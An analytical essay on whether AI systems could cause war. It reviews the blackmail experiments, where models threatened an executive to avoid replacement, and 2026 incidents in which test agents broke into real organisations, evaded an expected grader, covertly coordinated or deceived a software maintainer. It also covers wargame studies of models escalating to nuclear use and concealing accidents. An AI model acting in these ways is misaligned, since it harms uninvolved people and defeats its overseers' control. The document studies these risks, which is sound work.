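AI systems have no government, so it isn't obvious how they could fight a war together. Goldstein suggests that they could learn to cooperate gradually, perhaps by going on strike, then by pooling money for research, and later by setting up their own police and taxes. They also might not need a state, since most wars today are civil wars. A group of identical copies could fight as guerrillas, especially in a country with weak institutions.

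A more basic difficulty is that he starts with AI systems that are as powerful as humanity and have conflicting goals. He gives reasons to expect such systems, including instrumental convergence, but Thorstad and LeCun would contest those reasons. If designers can reliably build machines that accept shutdown, there is no dispute for the bargaining model to analyse.

The assumption that people would be on one side and AI systems on the other is also doubtful. Governments already use AI systems against each other, so a future war might well have people and machines on both sides. Goldstein recommends giving each AI system a strong national identity to make it harder for them to unite against people. This might prevent the war he describes, but it could also make the systems more willing to fight other countries.

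Some of Goldstein's other remedies are modest, such as better tests of what AI systems can do and limits on how fast they improve. Others are far more radical, such as giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, a territory of their own (possibly in Antarctica), and property rights so that they have a reason to trade. Trade and territory would give AI systems more to lose in a war. But they would also add to the resources AI systems could fight with, and he lists an expected growth in AI power among the reasons for people to attack first.

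## What AI agents have done in pursuit of assigned tasks

Thorstad's examples of systems that learned the wrong goal were very simple, such as one that put a bucket over its head. Since 2025, developers and testers have reported much more capable agents going beyond the limits of their tasks, in several cases by entering strangers' computers. These reports are the best available evidence on whether a system with no evident desires will exceed its limits to finish a task.

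### Blackmail at a fictional company

Boudry discusses an email agent that threatened to expose an executive's affair. The example comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study that tested 16 models from several developers in the agent's role. The instructions gave the model a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, but did not suggest blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

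Lynch and colleagues then varied the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. When the company shared the model's goal and had no plan to replace it, none of the models blackmailed anyone. The threat of replacement alone led some models to blackmail, and a conflict over goals alone led some to leak company secrets. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room, and most of the models canceled the call for help at least some of the time. Telling the models not to endanger people or exploit private information reduced the blackmail, in one comparison from 96% to 37%, but did not end it.

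In a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic attributes this conduct to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, and says it knew of no such case outside tests. Lynch and colleagues concede that they left the model few other options and put the threat to the model right next to the means of blackmail. The percentages therefore describe a model with few other options in one kind of story, and they don't show how often agents blackmail people.

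### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its public model GPT-5.6 Sol from hacking, though most of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the specified way, an unintended flaw in the test.

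OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. Many agents with impossible tasks had looked for another way to pass and found that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal system. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, where they reached private code and database records.

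Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks, and they could have passed by handing it in. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by a forbidden route. Hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to learn how to fool this grader, but OpenAI had not installed one. An automated review of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scoring system, 89 in solutions or other agents' work, and 21 in helping other agents. Wijk and his colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely.

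The investigation found that agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside what the user had authorised. One dealt with this by noting that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it too. These findings contradict an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulation. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

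Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. One ended its run early, with much of its computing budget unused, after others had urged it to sacrifice itself, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have fought to stay on. These agents generally thought they could no longer succeed at their own tasks, so their conduct doesn't refute instrumental convergence, but it shows that agents can attack a stranger without putting their own survival first.

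A serious weakness of the investigation is that Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, because the records were so long. They could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report.

OpenAI blames misalignment as well as the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop (2026) reported that the company concluded the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security. People at the company also missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI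 investigated, wiped the shared system and restarted the tests, but within days a new set of agents was using the system to communicate again.

### Tests with an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations in total. In each of the six runs, Claude's task was to get a hidden flag from a fictional network by any method. Claude was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. Anthropic's usual filters against misuse were off.

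The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four of these runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published booby-trapped software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had written early on that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
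- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped once it had concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic reports no evidence that a model pursued a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of Mythos 5, which acted on a false belief that its instructions had encouraged. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it no longer held that belief. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and according to the news site OODA Loop, its review had missed a fourth incident, from January.

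The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes 122 runs in July with seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding protected data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

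In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still misbehaved. AISI could not establish when, or to what extent, the agent believed its targets were real.

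A second testing organisation reported similar attempts to hack outside systems, some of them successful, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit who grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

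### When the task was not hacking

The agents were assigned to hack in all of those tests, so it is not surprising that they did. Later reports are about agents with more ordinary work.

An experimental OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines entered restricted parts of an Australian government system without being asked to, according to Financiarul.ro's *Un agent OpenAI a intrat fără permisiune într-un sistem al guvernului australian*, which cites the broadcaster CNA. The agent lacked some of the protections on OpenAI's public products, and the company said the agent had not reached patients' medical records. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), citing the New York Times, mentions at least four more incidents at government and university websites, one of which followed a simple request to retrieve data. The agents also targeted sites of the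 US Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*.

Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes several cases involving Anthropic. During a statistics project, a Claude agent got past a paywall to obtain vote counts in Georgia while early voting was under way. Another, assigned to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a fake tip about an unsolved homicide. A third was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form, couldn't open it, and submitted the real one. None of these actions was sophisticated, and submitting the real form might have been a mistake.

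In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to get the official answers to mathematics problems in a test that the research organisation Epoch AI runs. The problems did not exist, and the company repeatedly told the agents never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), the agents probed Epoch's website for administrators' credentials and posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

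These cases show that an agent can break into a government system without being assigned to hack anything. A rate can't be calculated from them because nobody has published how many similar tasks ended without trouble.

### How much role-play explains

Boudry and Krier think the model in the blackmail experiment was only continuing a story. If so, its output is evidence about fiction rather than about what the model would pursue elsewhere.

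*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticizes more broadly the research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. The paper, written at AISI a year before the institute's own incident, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Trainers reported remarkable conversations with chimpanzees, but later analysis found that much of the signing imitated the trainers or responded to their cues. The paper argues that the work on AI has similar faults: reliance on striking anecdotes, experiments without proper controls, no clear theory of what scheming is, and the use of words like "want" and "pretend" before showing that they apply.

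Role-play is a good explanation of the blackmail, but one result counts against the simplest version of it. When Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. A model playing along with an obvious fiction should blackmail more often when it says it is in a test. The result doesn't rule out role-play, though, since a model immersed in a role might write that the story is real because the character would think so.

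Mythos 5's booby-trapped software fits a related explanation, that the model mistakenly believed the world around it wasn't real. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit, because the agents kept noting that the company was real and off limits. Role-play predicts very little in that case, since it could describe both the agents whose excited messages read like those of hackers in a heist and the agent that refused to take part. A plainer explanation is that training had rewarded models for passing tests, and these models kept trying to pass after the permitted route had closed. Role-play explains the Australian case least well, because no familiar genre has a researcher break into a ministry while looking up medicine spending.

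Most of this evidence still lacks controls. Anthropic says its three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and nobody has rerun the Hugging Face episode with solvable tasks. AISI's evidence comes closest to a controlled comparison, since some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to finish the task properly.

Sceptics can also point out that people created the conditions for nearly every incident by setting impossible tasks, leaving connections open, switching off filters and ordering agents never to stop. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. These are good reasons not to expect the same conduct from an office chatbot. They are less reassuring about armed forces, which work with bad information and broken equipment and sometimes give orders that can't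 be carried out. Armed forces also give orders to hold a position whatever happens, which are not very different from an instruction never to give up.

Whether an agent was acting a part, misreading its situation or knowingly breaking a rule made no difference to the companies whose credentials the agents took, but it matters for prevention. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said clearly which systems were in scope. The ExploitGym agents, however, were clearly told to use only one specified weakness, and they went to great lengths to get around that instruction. Better instructions may be enough to stop a confused agent, but stopping one that knowingly breaks rules requires a barrier it can't get past.

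The agents in these cases had no weapons, and the damage was to data, software and trust. The cases are evidence that human control can fail and that an agent may use forbidden means when permitted ones run out. Both would have to happen, among other things, before an agent's task led to a war. The cases are not evidence that an agent would choose to kill people, and AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour it observed is outside its tests.

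### How an intrusion could look like an act of state

An intrusion could still lead towards war if the victim were a government that mistook it for another government's work. Suppose an American company's agent, asked to compile statistics on grain shipments, enters the network of a foreign port that is also a naval base. The port's defenders can see that somebody has broken in from abroad, but not that the agent was only asked for statistics.

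They would have good reasons to suspect Washington. States already use AI for espionage. Rankiteo's *Incident Score* describes a campaign, run mainly by AI, that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The US Army has been looking for agents that would disable an adversary's networks, and the Pentagon's portal offers ChatGPT. The agent might also have covered its tracks, which an observer would ordinarily take as a sign of guilt. AISI's agent used an anonymity network, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through another company's hijacked system.

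The purpose of an intrusion is also hard to determine. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states break into each other's networks for defensive reasons too, and that the victim often can't tell this from preparation for an attack. If the port's government believed its ships were about to lose communications, it might send them to sea or strike first.

Washington would deny everything, and might be telling the truth. OpenAI learned of the intrusion at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had contained it, called the FBI and gone public, according to a Reuters report relayed by CTech. OpenAI has said that the report contains inaccuracies, without specifying them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs from OpenAI's own presentation that the company found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel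 some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A government that knew even less could only say that it had ordered nothing, and a guilty government would say the same. This is a new form of Fearon's problem of private information, because the innocent side has no easy way to prove its innocence.

In peacetime, the source of such intrusions has come to light. *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach of his government's system "obviously unacceptable". He could name OpenAI as the operator, however, and Australia is an American ally. India learned of intrusions by agents under test because the developers reported them. None of the affected organisations had noticed anything, according to Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*.

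Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack eight days later. A crisis might not leave that much time. In 1914, the shelling of Belgrade began eight days after Russia's warning to the German ambassador.

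## What language models do in simulated crises

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents led a country or controlled missiles. Researchers have studied what language models do in that position by putting them in charge of simulated states during a crisis. These wargames can show whether a model will start a war without being told to. But the researchers also write the model's role, its options and the rules for winning, which greatly affect the results.

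### Early experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one language model lead eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. They named each nation after a colour and gave it a history and goals loosely based on a real country's. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it. Each day the copies chose among 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. Some games began in peace, others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

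Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulated crises, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated, and most did so even when the game began in peace. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, escalated most. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

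The game had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. This finding is weaker than The Strategist's claim that models use force more readily than people do.

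A model may also give different advice each time someone describes the same crisis to it. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found this in all five models it tested. The models' recommendations differed in substance as well as phrasing, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied newer models in longer crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear superpowers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

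On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (its signal) and chose what it would really do (its action), without seeing the other side's choice. A model could therefore bluff, and Payne could measure how often its actions matched its signals. They matched about 75% of the time for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals, but at higher levels, 60 to 70% of its actions went further than it had announced.

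The models chose from a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They received a description of each step but not the number Payne had assigned to it. Usually, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A large enough lead won the game outright.

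#### Nuclear use and the missing concessions

Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Payne's count appears to include every step above the threshold, some of which are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. It also appears to include actions that a random accident rule had raised to a higher step. The rate of deliberate tactical use may therefore be somewhat lower, but it would still be remarkable, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

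Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after 25% of them.

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory steps, the mildest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of all choices). Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

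The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. A side that made a concession lost more territory than one that stood still, and it got nothing in return, because the game gave no credit for saving lives or avoiding a war. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, Payne told the models that allies would defect if they backed down. Unlike the two sides in Fearon's model, neither side could gain from a settlement, because the winner was whoever held more territory, even though combat wore down both armies.

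#### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight deadline games. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games, including those against itself, and in every deadline game. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat, and it launched a limited strike.

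Payne thinks training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out, so the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. He concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

The deadline may not explain the whole change, because some of the deadline scenarios were also much more frightening. In one, Payne told both sides that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leaders. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the time limits from that of the scenarios' content. But GPT-5.2 also turned aggressive in the contest over minerals, where the stakes were mainly economic, so the deadline probably had an effect of its own.

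A safety tester who saw GPT-5.2 play only the open-ended games would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious to be useful.

#### Three full nuclear wars

The top of the ladder was strategic nuclear war, an all-out attack on the enemy's cities. Models reached it three times. According to Payne, only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario in which both sides feared an imminent attack. He attributes the other two cases, both involving GPT-5.2, to his accident rule. When a side chose any nuclear step, even a threat, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

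In several footnotes, Payne contradicts this and writes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic war itself. The accident explanation is more likely. The warning is one step below the top of the ladder and the tactical campaign is three steps below it, so the rule could have produced both results. GPT-5.2 had also described the campaign as "strictly limited to military targets", which fits the lower step much better than an attack on cities.

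Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Payne prompted that side to consider telling its opponent, but no model did. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression, and some models planned to exploit the confusion. Fearon describes leaders who hide their strength or resolve. The models instead hid a mistake, although admitting it might have calmed the other side.

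### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne's games give long records of a few crises. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, took the opposite approach in August 2026. International relations experts wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and chooses one of five options:

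- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

Jensen and colleagues put different countries in the same situation. In some versions, they added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every version five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

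Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58% of them.

Part of the difference from Payne's figures arises because a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns, and each turn were independent, it would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, which is still far below 64%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rewards for escalation in Payne's game and from opponents that were also escalating.

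The benchmark's most worrying result for anyone who wants advice from a model is that the answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 this figure was 42%. Two officers who asked a model the same question could therefore get opposite advice on whether to choose a nuclear option. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

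The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences may be appropriate. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, raising the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, with no significant change for the other five models.

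Nobody has yet put these scenarios to human experts, so the benchmark can't show whether the models threaten nuclear war more often than people would. Its format also leaves out much of what a government does in a crisis, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options in a sample of escalation questions, and the models did so in 12 of 64 answers.

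### The same decision in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether a model's decision depends on the language of the question. The model advises a country called Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a fictional resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so Beta can't retaliate. Touchent wrote the first nine of ten rounds in advance and asked nine models to decide only the last. In the instructions, Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, but didn't mention civilians or ethics.

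Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave very different advice in English and Japanese:

| Alpha's position | Launched in English | Launched in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with Beta | 93% | 17% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% |

Touchent tested whether the language of the question or of the reasoning was responsible by keeping the question in English and telling Claude which language to reason in. When Alpha was already winning, Claude launched in 93% of runs if it reasoned in English and in 37% if it reasoned in Japanese. In Japanese it often wrote about moral duty and millions of lives, although the instructions mentioned neither. Touchent suspects that nuclear weapons have different associations in Japanese because Japanese writing about them has a large vocabulary for the survivors and remains of the atomic bombings.

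Claude Opus 4.6, a related model, had translated the prompts, so the translations might have made Claude more cautious. But when Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1, which had no part in the translation, also launched less often in Japanese, in 13% of runs instead of 53%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

One of them was GPT-5.2, which appears in all three of the 2026 studies and behaves very differently from one to the next.

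| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Open-ended games | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | Crossed the tactical threshold in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single decisions as an adviser | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Last move, no retaliation possible | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |

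These rates measure different things and can't be compared directly. Each describes GPT-5.2 in a particular situation with particular instructions, so it would be wrong to quote any one of them as the model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

### Reducing escalation with instructions and settings

If wording can make a model more aggressive, it should also be able to make one more cautious. Elbaum and Panter tested this in 2025 by repeating the peaceful version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran the game ten times under each condition and scored each action from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation.

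| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| Ask the model to weigh its objectives against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 |
| Reduce the randomness of its answers almost to zero | 3.33 |
| Ask it to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 |

Asking the models to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. The request took fewer than 50 extra words in a prompt of about 1,800. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is premature to restrict the use of language models in national security, because users with no technical training can control much of the risk themselves.

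This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and ten runs for each change. Escalation still increased over the 14 days, but more slowly. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a lower escalation score could mean that the model showed better judgment or that it simply conceded more. They note that escalation is sometimes the right response.

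People can push a model towards escalation as easily as away from it, perhaps without noticing. Touchent's instruction to reason in English mentioned neither weapons nor winning, yet it raised Claude's launch rate from 40% to 93% when Alpha was already winning. An officer who added a similar line to a prompt would have no reason to expect it to affect the advice.

### How much the simulations can show

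Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to give firm statistical support for all his findings. The small sample is a bigger problem for the details than for the main results. Gemini chose strategic war only once, which is little evidence of how often it would do so again. But GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures also needed more checking, since Payne reports comeback victories in 8 of 21 games in one place and in 12 games, or 35%, in another.

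Critics can also object that nothing real was at stake. A model that recognises a game may play to win, as a person might readily sacrifice a city in a board game. Touchent told the models that the task was a simulation, because several refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Touchent replies, correctly, that researchers now commonly test models this way, but that doesn't show that a model would behave the same way if it believed the weapons were real. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and those models escalated too, though nobody knows whether the models believed this.

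Payne anticipates the complaint that his Cold War setting steered the models towards brinkmanship. He replies that the models kept their own styles when they switched sides, and that the same briefings led to very different games. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16. This shows that the briefing alone did not determine how the models played, but it could still have pushed all of them towards escalation while leaving some more aggressive than others.

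Realism is a further difficulty. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) objects that many simulations give models too much freedom, whereas professional exercises impose fixed roles, limited options and a set sequence of decisions. Payne's game had all three, so the objection applies better to other work. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says that it does not aim to show that models behave like states or human leaders. Payne, more ambitiously, hopes that simulations can help explain real crises, but only after researchers have established where models reason like people and where they don't.

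Newer models may also behave differently. Payne expected the models he tested to be out of date soon, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, is already newer than the GPT-5.2 he used. The exact percentages are therefore an unreliable guide to current systems, but that is no reason to assume that escalation is no longer a problem. Models released two years after Rivera's still crossed nuclear thresholds, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model would escalate catastrophically in military use.

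### Whose aims the models pursued

In all these studies, the researchers supplied the aim. Rivera's nations had written goals, Payne's leaders had territory to win, and Touchent's adviser had orders to come out ahead. The results are therefore evidence of how a model acts in an assigned role, but they can't show what it wants, if it wants anything.

The models sometimes wrote as if they had egos. In one of Payne's games, Claude played the leader of a declining superpower and warned that looking weak "would end my personal legacy". But Payne's briefing listed personal legacy among that leader's main concerns, and a model playing that part would probably write such a sentence whether or not it had any pride of its own. Boudry's point about role-play applies here, though playing the role was enough to produce nuclear threats within the game.

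There is little sign of a drive to attack either, since GPT-5.2 was aggressive only when it faced a deadline. The models' restraint was no more dependable. Payne describes Claude Sonnet 4 as having a bright line at all-out nuclear war, which it never chose, though it often threatened cities. A later version, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended destroying a defenceless country in 97% of Touchent's English runs in which its side was losing. The two versions may differ, but a developer who relied on Sonnet 4's restraint to predict how Sonnet 4.6 would behave would have been badly mistaken.

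Payne suggests that models may cross nuclear thresholds because they lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The Strategist makes a similar argument about the survival instinct. But lack of fear probably isn't the full explanation, because in Touchent's experiment Claude launched far less often in Japanese than in English, though it presumably felt no more fear in Japanese. What it had learned from text seems to have been enough to restrain it in Japanese.

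The clearest support for the worry about assigned goals comes from the runs in which Alpha was already winning. Touchent had asked only for more of the resource than Beta, and Alpha led by 55% to 10%. It could have kept that lead by matching Beta's strongest conventional attack. In one English run, Claude wrote that it had already won on points but that "the mission is to maximize control", and it launched to take the rest. In one of its Japanese runs, GPT-5.2 wrote that the game did not penalize a launch. Like Russell's coffee robot, it had a goal and no penalty for the harm it did in pursuing it.

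Rivera and colleagues expect operators to give real military models goals and historical context in much the same way. A staff officer who asks a model how to win a confrontation also gives it an aim, and may leave out downsides that seem too obvious to mention. Another officer would probably take them into account without being told. These experiments suggest that whether a language model does so can depend on details as small as the language it reasons in.

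## Escalation caused by machine error and machine speed

In the simulated crises, researchers gave each model a side and usually a contest to win. Machines can also bring two countries closer to war when nobody is trying to win. People may act on a false report that a machine produced, or two automated systems may react to each other before anyone can intervene. If CNN's sources are right, US forces came close to the first kind of disaster in the spring of 2026. There is no known military example of the second kind, but something similar happened on the American stock market in 2010.

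### The Chinese ship

CNN published its story on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the sequence of events:

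1. An analyst at a special operations command had some intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. It came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii.
2. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to put this finding into the format of a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
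4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely. They discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off.

The ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

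Nobody in this account wanted a war with China. The analyst wanted a finished report, and the commanders presumably wanted to keep nuclear components away from an enemy. The chatbot's mistake was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces as fluently as a true one. Hallucinations require no motive, because a model that has learned to write plausible text will sometimes write plausible text that is wrong. If a war had followed, it would have been accidental in the sense used here, because a false alarm would have started it, just as the faulty screens of 1979 and 1980 might have started one.

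#### How much is confirmed

CNN's story relies on four unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* report that not all four vouched for every part of it, though some other outlets attribute the whole account to all four.
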